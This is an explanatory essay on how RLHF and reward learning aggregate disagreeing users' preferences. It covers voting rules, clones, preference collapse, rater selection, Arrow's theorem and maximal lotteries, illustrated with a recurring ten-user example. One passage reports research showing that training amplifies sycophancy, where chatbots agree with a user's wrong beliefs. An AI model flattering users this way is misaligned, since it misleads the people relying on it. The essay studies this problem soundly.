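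The Borda count passes the equal-weight test because every user has the same number of points to give. It does badly on acceptability when it chooses A over C, because A is worth nothing to four of the users and the others would be only slightly worse off with C.

### Near-copies can change the winner

Answer D could be a reworded version of C. Adding it would then tell the developer almost nothing new about what the users want, yet it changes the winner from A to C. Near-copies of B can have a similar effect. Add two of them to the original three answers, with every user ranking them just below B:

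| Answers on the list | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 12 | 8 | 10 | A |
| With one near-copy of C | 18 | 12 | 20 | C |
| With two near-copies of B | 24 | 28 | 22 | B |

B gets 20 of its 28 points from beating its own copies. Six of the ten users still rank it below both A and C.

Voting theorists call near-identical options clones. Elections rarely have many of them, but Halpern and colleagues explain that they are common in feedback data, because a language model tends to give a few main answers in many wordings. The number of versions of each answer depends largely on the model and how the developer sampled from it. A developer, or someone trying to manipulate the system, could shift the result by adding paraphrases, without changing anyone's opinion.

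Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-copies, however close they are to the original. They also demonstrate the problem with descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three kinds of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. The reward model gave its highest average score to descriptions about romance on the original data, but to descriptions about art after the researchers added near-copies. The demonstration was small, and the researchers say it does not show how common the problem is in practice.

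Their remedy gives less weight to responses that have many close neighbours. It treats every possible response as a point in a space, with similar responses close together. A response's weight is the share of that space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data. A near-copy therefore takes most of its weight from the original and barely changes the weights of other responses. The developer multiplies each comparison's term in the loss by the weights of the two responses. In the Paris test, this kept the average scores for the three topics roughly the same with and without the copies.

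The developer could give A and C a third of the weight each and split the last third equally among B and its two copies. If each answer also counts as tied with itself, the weighted Borda scores are 0.57 for A, 0.54 for B and 0.50 for C. A narrowly wins again, and B scores well above the 0.43 it would get without copies. The proof that the remedy works assumes that people are almost equally likely to prefer either of two near-copies, but all ten users here reliably prefer B to its copies.

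Reweighting also depends on how the developer measures similarity. A common method uses a language model to turn each response into a list of numbers, then measures the distance between the lists. This method may treat two answers as nearly identical when they differ by one word that matters a great deal to some users, such as "may" instead of "must" in an account of a religious duty. If the measure barely detects the difference between two groups' views, the reweighting will treat the views as copies and reduce the weight of both.

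### What happens when developers keep only the majority's verdict

Halpern and colleagues note that if a developer takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, the fitted scores instead follow Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat in a majority vote. A still wins because it beats both B and C, while C beats only B and B beats neither. Copies make no difference in this example, because A also beats D and every version of B by six votes to four.

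But in the simplified data, a 6–4 result looks the same as a unanimous one. A never loses, so raising its score always lowers the Bradley-Terry loss. The size of A's lead then depends on when the developer stops training, or on any penalty for large scores, and no longer on how many users agreed.

The two rules can also choose different winners. With D on the list, the Borda count picks C and Copeland's rule picks A. A developer who uses majority labels to clean the data may therefore change which answer the system gives. When only one rater judges each pair, as in most of the InstructGPT comparisons, there is no majority to take, so the Borda result applies.

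### From a narrow lead to a single answer

Under either rule, the reward model only scores the responses, and policy training determines how often users see each one. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers two responses that divide raters 51 to 49. An accurate reward model scores the first only 0.04 higher. If the developer maximises the score with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the trained policy gives the first response every time, because any chance of giving the second would lower the average score.

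With a penalty, the result depends on its strength, β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often a fully trained policy gives the more popular response if the starting model gave both responses equally often.

| Users' preferences | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | No penalty |
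|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 60% | 98% | 100% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 98% | Over 99.9% | 100% |

At β = 0.1, a model that began by giving A, B and C equally often would end up giving A about 93% of the time, C 6% and B 0.4%, even though four of the ten users like B best.

In the extreme form of this, which Xiao and colleagues call "preference collapse", the system almost completely disregards what a minority prefers. They stress that this can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Stopping training early reduces the effect but does not remove the cause, because training still moves the policy toward a skewed target.

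A stronger penalty only partly solves the problem because it keeps the policy close to the starting model, whose response frequencies may not match anyone's preferences. If the starting model gives one response 90% of the time and users prefer the other by 51 to 49, training with β = 1 still leaves the first response at about 90%.

Policy training can magnify biases that raters share, just as it can magnify majority opinions. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse chatbots' tendency to agree with a user's stated beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. Roughly, they find that training strengthens this tendency when responses that agree with the user have a higher average reward than responses that do not. Raters who slightly favour agreement can create this gap.

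These calculations describe a perfectly trained policy, which real training only approaches. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the results of real training in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had given different answers. They then trained three open models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. If the models reproduced the mixture, one trained on 70% Democratic answers would side with Democrats on about 70% of the questions.

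All five training sequences tested overshot the mixture on questions that the training data had covered in different wording. On questions the data had not covered, the models moved in the same direction but less far. Every sequence began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The overshoot was large when training stopped there or ended with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. It was smallest when training ended with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward model or drift penalty, so the formula for RLHF cannot fully explain the overshoot. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed much closer to the mixture.

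The lean toward one group was sometimes hard to undo. In tests on one of the models, a second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture made it side with both groups about equally again, but DPO on a balanced mixture changed the lean only slightly.

A user in the minority might not mind a one-sided default if they could ask for a different view. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether this still works after training. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions to train three models to favour one side of six cultural divides, such as individualism against collectivism. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on almost every new question. As training continued, they also became worse at taking the other side when instructed to. The same happened on topics left out of training,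 and eventually in open-ended answers.

Most of these experiments used a completely one-sided training signal, while deployed models learn from many signals at once. But majority labels can also produce a one-sided signal when the public is divided, because a 60–40 split gives the reward model the same label as unanimous agreement.

Refusals explained only a small share of the failures. In most cases the model could no longer identify which answer matched the view it had been asked to take. Dierking and colleagues then trained the models only to recognise which answer fits which view. This restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged. Users in the minority could therefore get an answer from their own perspective again, if they knew to ask for it.

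## What is lost before any rule is applied?

So far, all ten users have taken part and reported complete rankings, so the only question was how to combine those rankings. Real developers hear from only some people, restrict the answers they can give, and often keep only part of what they say. If a perspective is lost at this stage, no rule applied later can restore it.

### Who gives the feedback

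The 40 or so contractors who judged InstructGPT's responses were a narrow group, and researchers have since collected feedback much more widely. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues released PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that people's preferences about AI behaviour are subjective and depend on context. In 2025, Lily Zhang and colleagues studied 15,000 people in five countries. They found that preferences varied significantly less among 21 leading language models than among the people, according to *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues).

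Ali and colleagues also tested how much the choice of raters matters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and aimed for a balance of gender, age, ethnicity and political views. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale, so they most likely describe the odds of a higher rating rather than differences in average score.

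The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on one group's feedback at a time. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than models trained on men's, by 3.4 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 5.0 points, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.7. The differences are small, and they are hard to interpret because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but it could give a model trained on Black participants' ratings a lower score even if that model suited Black users better.

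Group labels also capture only part of the variation. The researchers found that agreement about toxicity within each group ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A developer who recruits one conservative or one Black rater therefore learns little about what the rest of that group thinks.

Recruiting from one group can turn a nearly even split into an apparent majority. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about state privileges for the Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and other indigenous peoples. Nationally, 49% supported the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported them, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. A developer who recruited mostly from one of these groups would record a clear majority for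 that group's view.

Small panels can lose a minority by chance. If a developer picks three of the ten users at random, there is a one-in-six chance that all three belong to the majority, and a one-in-three chance that at least two belong to the minority, which would reverse the majority's verdict. Panels can also shrink after selection. For a study in Malaysia, Chua and colleagues selected 44 volunteers to cover different ethnic groups and ages, but only 20 remained after the tasks and quality checks. Some of the older age bands had only one person left.

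### What raters are allowed to say

Raters can choose only among the responses they see. If the models that write those responses vary less than people do, some views will never appear among them. Suppose the developer shows the ten users only A and C. The four in the minority pick C, and the data contain no sign that they prefer B.

The mix of comparisons also matters, because the Borda count scores each response against its rivals. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much different political groups valued each option in 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, then varied how often each option appeared as a rival. Changing the mix could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top option on 136.

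Most feedback interfaces also make raters pick a single best response. Chua and colleagues instead let people accept as many responses as they wanted. They based 107 prompts on contested topics from Malaysian online discussions, used language models to write three responses to each, and assigned three participants to each prompt at random. This produced 321 "preference events", each containing one person's verdicts on three responses.

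Participants accepted more than one response in 225 of the 321 events (70%), exactly one in 90, and none in six. The researchers use a question about Malaysia's independence to show how two answers can both be acceptable. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed only in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A rater who accepts both dates would have to reject one in a forced choice.

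On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. Chua and colleagues call the responses that a single-winner rule would discard "hidden consensus". The 79% is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each participant had accepted each response independently at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have met the same criterion.

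The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For one prompt about using the Malay language in a private company, all three accepted a response with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business practice. The study had no comparison group making forced choices, so it does not measure how much agreement a forced choice creates.

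Acceptance ratings would help the ten users. If each of them accepts any answer worth at least 0.5, all ten accept C, six accept A and four accept B. A forced choice between A and C would record only a 6–4 win for A. But the result depends on the threshold people use. At 0.65, only the six in the majority accept C, so C ties with A.

Forced choices also record a vote even from people who have no preference. Pooled comparisons already look the same whether people hold firm opposing views or waver, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third case, in which nobody has a preference. A developer who has only anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases, but might want to personalise the answers if views are firm, average out the noise if people waver, and ask a better question if they have no preference.

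Adding an option to abstain to the interface shows how many people have no preference, and asking the same person twice shows how much of the disagreement lasts. In a large population that splits 60–40 between A and C, as the ten users do, two people drawn at random disagree 48% of the time. A person with a settled view gives the same answer twice, but if the split were pure noise, one person's two answers would also differ 48% of the time. The gap between how often two people disagree and how often one person's answers differ therefore measures lasting disagreement. The method assumes that the second answer does not depend on the first, so people who remember their first answer and repeat it will seem more settled than they are. Saravanan and colleagues have tested the method only on simulated data.

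A single overall rating can hide one person's mixed feelings about a response. Of the responses that Ali and colleagues' participants rated emotionally aware, they also rated 21% toxic and 34% stereotypically biased. Developers lose more information when they simplify the ratings afterwards. To test this, Ali and colleagues trained the seven models on different versions of 5,475 toxicity ratings, covering 1,761 prompt-response pairs with at least two raters each. They then had GPT-4o-mini score the results against models without the extra training.

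| Version of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each pair | −0.229 |
| All ratings, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| All ratings, reduced to two points, without neutral ratings | −0.198 |
| Majority rating for each pair | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only pairs with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and the five-point scale reduced it 22% more than the two-point scale. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Some of the difference may come from the amount of data, though, because majority voting leaves about a third as many labels and requiring full agreement removes roughly 85% of the pairs.

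Averaging also leaves one label per pair, yet it did almost as well as keeping everything. One likely reason is that a single rater's strong objection moves an average but often leaves a majority label unchanged. Averaging gives dissenters some influence, but an observer can't recover their views from the result. The outcome measure also provides little information about minorities as such, since a model can become less toxic without expressing more perspectives.

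### What comparisons cannot show

Even if a developer avoids all these problems, hears from all ten users and records every comparison correctly, the data do not show how strongly anyone prefers one answer to another. In the table below, the majority's utility for C is 0.1 instead of 0.7, and everything else is unchanged.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of six users | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Each of four users | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
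| New average | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Original average | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.66 |

All ten users rank the answers as they did before, so every comparison has the same result. But A now has the highest average utility, and C has gone from best to worst. A rule that uses only comparisons must treat the two cases alike, so it misses the highest average in at least one. Researchers call the worst-case loss of this kind distortion.

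If users sometimes waver, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, their comparisons contain some information about how strong their preferences are, but not enough to identify the average strength. Suppose three quarters of users pick the first of two responses 70% of the time, and the other quarter pick it only 2% of the time. The first response then wins 53% of all comparisons. In Bradley-Terry units, it is worth 0.85 more than the second to each user in the larger group and 3.9 less to each user in the smaller one, so on average it is worse by 0.34. A population in which everyone picks the first response 53% of the time would produce the same data, but in that population the first response is better by 0.12.

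This happens because the logistic curve flattens out for strong preferences. Doubling the smaller group's dislike from 3.9 to 7.8 would lower their chance of picking the response only from 2% to 0.04%, which hardly affects the total. Halpern and colleagues explain that the same problem arises unless the chance of choosing a response rises linearly with the utility gap. Shirali and colleagues prove that when a population has two or more types of user, a developer cannot in general identify the response with the highest average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many they collect.

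Egalitarian objectives, which also consider how utility is spread among users, face a further difficulty because they depend on what users disagree about. Suppose half of all users like long answers, the other half like short ones equally strongly, and nobody cares about tone. Any comparison between a longer and a shorter answer then splits evenly. Comparisons would also split evenly if users were divided over tone instead, so the two cases look the same with only one comparison per user. Yet someone who wants to avoid serving one half at the other's expense should choose a medium length in the first case and a neutral tone in the second.

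### Asking each person for a little more

A second comparison from each user can separate these cases. If the population is divided over length, a person who picks the longer answer once will pick it again, whatever the tone. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this idea. It assumes that a user's utility for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, and that the weights have the same overall size for everyone. It also assumes that the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen combination of features.

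Write θ for a user's list of weights and q for the difference in features between two responses. For random comparisons, Ge and colleagues show that

average of [q if the user prefers the first response, otherwise 0] = c × θ

where c is a known constant. If many users answer one random comparison each, averaging over all of them therefore gives the average θ, which is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. This does not contradict the earlier impossibility results, because the assumptions limit how much more strongly one user can feel than another. One comparison per user still says nothing reliable about the spread. Two comparisons per user reveal the whole distribution of θ, so a developer could then pursue an egalitarian objective or estimate how many people hold each view.

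A single graded comparison, in which people say whether they strongly prefer one response, can do the same, but the developer has to assume that "strongly" means the same to everyone. Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram and colleagues reached similar conclusions about one and two comparisons for users who answer with Bradley-Terry noise.

Without assumptions about how users' tastes are structured, two comparisons may be too few. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) allow each user to have any utilities between 0 and 1. They ask how many times a user must compare the same two language models on the same task before a developer can reliably rank the models by average utility. This number grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two models, so each time the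 gap halves, users need to give a fixed number of extra answers.

Let p be a user's chance of picking the first model. If each user answers d times, the developer can estimate the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p to the power d. But the utility gap depends on log(p/(1 − p)), and two populations can match on all those averages while differing in their average of log(p/(1 − p)). The possible difference shrinks as d increases.

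One of Aiyer and Shao's algorithms chooses the number of repeats at random for each user and task. In simulations it needed between 1 and 2.24 repeats on average, though some cases required more. Even that many may be hard to collect from volunteers. LM Arena, a website where visitors compare language models, had gathered 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three per person.

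Shirali and colleagues show how a developer could use linked answers in training. Standard DPO treats the share of users who prefer a response as if it depended only on m, the average utility gap. Their correction adds a term for V, the variance of that gap between users:

share who prefer the response ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V

Here σ is the logistic function and σ″ is its second derivative. In the example where a response wins 53% of comparisons, its average gap of −0.34 alone predicts a share of 42%. The added term raises the prediction to 50%. Standard estimation methods cannot find V from anonymous data, but pairs of judgments by the same person are enough to estimate it.

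Shirali and colleagues also consider much richer data, in which every type of user judges every pair of responses. A training loss can then recover the average utility exactly, because the unanimous verdicts contain enough information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that all types pick the first response, divided by the chance that all pick the second, equals exp(the sum of their utility gaps). But the paper proves that, with more than three types, any such loss that gets the average right must ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

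Shirali and colleagues tried this method with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The trained model's ranking agreed with the true average on 71.7% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. For the training data, they redrew the three verdicts on each pair until they matched. But the ten users would never agree on any pair, however often a developer asked them, so the method would learn nothing from them. As a more practical alternative, the researchers suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, though this requires knowing who belongs to which type.

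Asking people to pick the best of three responses can reveal which tastes go together, even if their choices are anonymous. Suppose two long responses and a short one each win half of their pairwise comparisons. If people who like one long response tend to like the other, the two compete for the same supporters, and the short response wins close to half of the three-way choices. If tastes for the three are unrelated and equally varied, each wins a third. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that pairwise comparisons cannot identify such correlations and that best-of-three choices can. The proof assumes that utilities follow a joint normal distribution across users.

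Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of each user's utility scale. Adding 1 to all the utilities of the six majority users in the original example changes none of their choices between answers, and average utility still favours C. But a rule that protects the worst-off user now picks B instead of C, because the four minority users are no better off than the others under any answer. Shirali and colleagues conclude that only a weighted sum of users' utilities gives a well-defined target for comparison data. A developer with egalitarian aims has to add an assumption about when two people are equally well off.

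Neither repeated questions nor three-way choices would show whether C is worth 0.7 or 0.1 to the majority of the ten users, because all ten always follow their rankings. The developer would need evidence about how strong their preferences are, and Halpern and colleagues note that the time people take to answer can provide some. A more direct method, based on Harsanyi's approach to utility, is to ask whether a user would rather have C for certain or a coin toss between A and B. The toss is worth 0.5 to each of the six users in the majority, so they would choose C if C is worth 0.7 to them and the toss if C is worth 0.1.

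## Can a better voting rule do justice to everyone?

Suppose the developer does have a complete and accurate ranking from every user. The Borda count is one way to combine these rankings. Researchers have proposed several others that also return one result for everybody, either a single answer or a single lottery over answers.

Many of these rules start from majority votes between pairs of responses. Among the ten users, A beats both B and C by six votes to four, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Anyone who favours majority rule has a reason to pick A, since every other response loses a vote against it. However, some groups have no Condorcet winner.

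### When majorities form a cycle

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with three people and three colours.

| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Red | Green | Blue |
| Second choice | Blue | Red | Green |
| Third choice | Green | Blue | Red |

Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Whichever colour wins, a majority would rather have one of the others. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the combined majority preferences form a loop, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

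A reward model cannot represent a cycle. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a vote of two to one requires a score gap of about 0.69. Red would have to score 0.69 above blue, blue 0.69 above green, and green 0.69 above red, which would put red about 2.1 above itself. The best fit gives all three colours the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair. The colour the system favours then depends on small accidents in training.

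If three people each ranked three options at random, the majority preferences would form a cycle one time in 18. Longer lists of responses contain more triples that could form a cycle. But real preferences are not random, and some patterns rule cycles out. Majorities never form a cycle if everyone agrees on how to order the responses along a line, for instance from shortest to longest, and likes a response less the further it lies from their favourite. The ten users fit this pattern, with C between A and B.

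### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Cycles help to explain the best-known result in social choice theory, which Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It concerns rules that take a ranking from each person and return one collective ranking. Arrow considered four conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too (unanimity).
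- How the collective ranking orders two options depends only on how people rank those two (independence).
- No single person's preferences always decide the result (no dictator).

With two options, majority voting meets all four. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule does.

Independence requires a rule to rank each pair of options using only people's votes on that pair. If the rule also treats all users and all options alike, the natural way to rank a pair is by majority, and majorities can form a cycle. Arrow's proof shows that giving some people more weight than others doesn't solve the problem, unless one person gets all the weight.

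The theorem applies to reward learning because scores always rank responses. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) points out that any reward model fitted to several people's comparisons must give up one of the four conditions, and that designers usually leave this choice implicit. In *Differential Voting* (2026), An, Nakshbandi and Du try to make the choice explicit by designing loss functions that match voting rules other than the Borda count.

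Standard training violates independence. The Borda count puts A ahead of C by 12 points to 10. If the four users in the minority swap B and C, so that they rank the answers C, B, A, then C wins by 14 points to 12, although no user has changed how they rank A against C.

This is less of a defect than it may seem, because independence stops a rule from using the rest of a person's ranking as a clue to how strongly they prefer one option to another. Strength of preference is often what a minority most needs to convey. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) warns against reading Arrow's theorem as proof that a democracy based on direct public input cannot work. It argues that the conditions a rule should meet depend on the decision. It also notes that a reward model, unlike an election, must score options that no voter has seen, so conditions written for elections need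 rewording before they apply.

One way around the theorem is to weaken independence. The economist Eric Maskin has proposed letting the result for two options also depend on how many others each person ranks between them, a condition that the Borda count meets. When the four moved B between C and A, that was some evidence that they now preferred C to A more strongly, and Maskin's condition lets a voting rule take it into account.

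Utilities offer a more complete way around Arrow's result. If everyone's utilities are on a common scale, adding them up meets all four conditions, since the totals for A and C depend only on what A and C are worth to each user. The common scale is essential, because Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds if one person's utilities can't be compared with another's. Setting each person's best available option to 1 and worst to 0 does not fully solve this, because adding an option can change a person's whole scale, so the ranking of A and C can again depend on other options.

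### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

The Borda count meets Arrow's unanimity condition, because a response that everyone prefers to another always earns more points. Standard training may not, because its link to the Borda count assumes that each response can take any score, whereas a real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied reward models that score each response by a weighted sum of a fixed list of features. They proved that fitting such a model can reverse a preference that everyone shares. Their proof covers a broad class of convex loss functions, including the Bradley-Terry loss. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof but note that the result still holds with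 the correct value.

To see how this happens with the ten users, suppose the reward model and the users all score answers by weighted sums of the same two features. The six users in the majority weight the features 1 and 3, and the four in the minority weight them −1 and 0. The developer adds B′, a lightly edited version of B. The values in the table are there only to show how each group ranks the answers.

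| | Features | Value to the six | Value to the four | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| C | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.3 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B′ | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

All ten users prefer B′ to B. Yet when the developer fits the Bradley-Terry model to every comparison, the best-fitting weights are about 0.19 and 0.13, and B′ scores below B. The two answers have almost the same features, so ranking them wrongly adds very little to the loss. Changing the weights to correct this would add more to the loss on the other pairs, where the features differ a lot.

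Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to spending a limited budget. When users disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction raises the loss, so disagreement keeps the weights small. The fit then allocates this limited weight to the most common or largest differences. In their simplest example, which has only one user, a model could match the user's ranking perfectly if its weights could grow freely. When the overall size of the weights is fixed, the best fit reverses one of that user's preferences.

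In the ten-user case, the mistake would do little harm because it is tiny and involves near-copies. Ge and colleagues also stress that their results are theoretical. Halpern and colleagues think the failure matters anyway, because unanimity is the clearest agreement a group can show and every standard voting rule respects it.

Training on majority verdicts does not fix the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that it makes the model follow the majority on every pair whenever some weighted sum can do so. But they also prove that no rule restricted to weighted sums can always respect unanimity if it uses only majority verdicts, since the verdict is the same whether the vote was 6–4 or 10–0.

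"Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" proposes a different rule, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. The rule fills the collective ranking from the top. At each place, it considers the responses that some weighted sum of features could put there and picks the one that wins the most head-to-head majority votes. The paper proves that the rule never ranks a response above one that everyone prefers to it, and that it matches the majority on every pair whenever some weighted sum can do so. The rule also runs efficiently. The proof assumes that each user's own ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features.

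For the ten users, this rule returns A, C, B′, B. That corrects the mistake about B′, but it is also exactly the six users' ranking. The other four influence only the order of two answers, on which everyone already agreed.

### Do richer models or better data help?

Hollender and Kraiczy show that models more flexible than the weighted sum can fail too. They first prove that, for polynomial reward functions with any fixed limit on the degree, there are cases with only two features and three users in which the best fit reverses a unanimous preference. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable limit on the parameters. They conjecture that it extends to fixed transformer architectures, the kind that language models use.

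Changing the data is more promising. For weighted sums, the best fit provably respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between responses equally, all the differences have the same length, and at least two users have different tastes. A developer can make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Covering all directions equally is harder and may require new comparisons.

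Even with such data, the fitted model can go against the majority on some pairs, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a fault. If two groups have different tastes, strict majority rule requires the model to adopt the larger group's taste completely, and to switch to the other group's taste as soon as that group passes 50%. They suggest that in many applications people may prefer something in between. A minority would clearly do better under such a compromise than under the Copeland-based rule, where the six impose their ranking.

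They also think unanimity matters most when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because a large group of people will rarely all agree.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that richer features have a cost of their own. They split a reward model's excess loss, meaning its loss beyond that of a perfect predictor of the group's votes, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from features that fail to tell different responses apart. The agreement cost comes from votes that no set of scores can match, such as cycles. Their main theorem gives a lower bound:

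excess loss ≥ 2e + ½ℓ²P

Here e is the average squared error from merging responses, and P is a weighted share of triples that form a cycle in which every majority exceeds 50% by at least a chosen margin. ℓ is the score gap that matches a majority of that size. The theorem puts a mild limit on how far apart the scores can be. As the features become more detailed, e never rises and a lower bound on P never falls.

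In the colour example, the cycle is hidden until the features distinguish red from green. Blue beats one of them and loses to the other by the same margin, so when the two are merged, every vote looks like a tie.

Dong and colleagues measured both parts on simulated data and on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues. With more detailed features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. They conclude that the best level of detail depends on the dataset.

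That conclusion needs some care, because a model with more detailed features can always reproduce the scores of a less detailed one, so its best possible total loss on the same population cannot be higher. In the colour example, the total loss is the same for both models because each gives all three colours equal scores. The low points in the middle probably reflect limits in the models' training or data. Less detailed features would also be a poor remedy for users, because they reduce the apparent conflict by ignoring differences that some users care about.

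Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far a weighted sum is from meeting the voting conditions. They add a separate correction to each response's score and look for the smallest total correction that makes the scores respect unanimity and, as far as cycles allow, majority votes. A developer cannot apply these corrections to new responses, so they also designed a method that makes the weighted sum itself violate the conditions less often. On a dataset of real people's judgments, this method produced 16% fewer violations than the usual Bradley-Terry fit.

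### Maximal lotteries

All these methods still produce a ranking. A lottery avoids having to break a cycle at an arbitrary point. To compare two lotteries, draw one response from each and ask what share of users prefers the first. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats on average in such votes. Write M(y, z) for the share of users who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. The maximal lottery is then the p that solves

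max over p of min over q of Σ p(y) q(z) M(y, z)

where the sum is over all pairs of responses. This is the solution of a two-player game in which each player picks a response and the one with more votes wins by the margin. For Ana, Bob and Carla, it gives each colour one third of the time.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the same idea to a language model. It skips the reward model and looks for the policy with the best result against its toughest opponent:

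max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

Here P is the chance that a randomly chosen user prefers a response from π to one from π′. In practice, developers approximate the solution through self-play, in which the model competes against versions of itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that NLHF leads to the maximal lottery if users who are indifferent choose at random. They leave out any penalty for moving away from the starting model.

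They also explain that maximal lotteries offer a way around Arrow's theorem. Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt proved in 2020 that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets versions of Arrow's conditions when the outcome can be a lottery. Their result does not require collective preferences to be free of cycles. It assumes that a person's ranking of the options determines how they compare lotteries, so it ignores strength of preference. Someone who ranks A, C, B would have to be indifferent between C and a coin toss between A and B, but the six users clearly prefer C, which they value at 0.7, to the coin toss, which they value at 0.5.

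Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared the two training methods on a small language model prompted to name its favourite colour. They simulated five people: two preferred red, then green, then blue, and three preferred blue, then red, then green. With only red and blue as options, both methods produced blue. Adding green made RLHF switch to red almost every time, as expected from the Borda count, while the method based on maximal lotteries stayed with blue. On the three-person cycle, RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour, and the other method gave each colour about a third of the time. The experiment used one prompt and 2,048 simulated comparisons, so it mainly confirms that the mathematical results hold in a trained model.

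The researchers count the switch to red as a failure of RLHF. But red is nobody's last choice, and blue is the last choice of two of the five people. A rule that always follows the majority is less affected by irrelevant options, but here it rejects the compromise.

Nor do the probabilities in a maximal lottery match the number of people behind each option. Suppose nine people form a cycle of unequal strength:

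| Ranking | Users | First choice | Share of the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, green | 4 | Red | 5/9 |
| Blue, green, red | 3 | Blue | 1/9 |
| Green, red, blue | 2 | Green | 3/9 |

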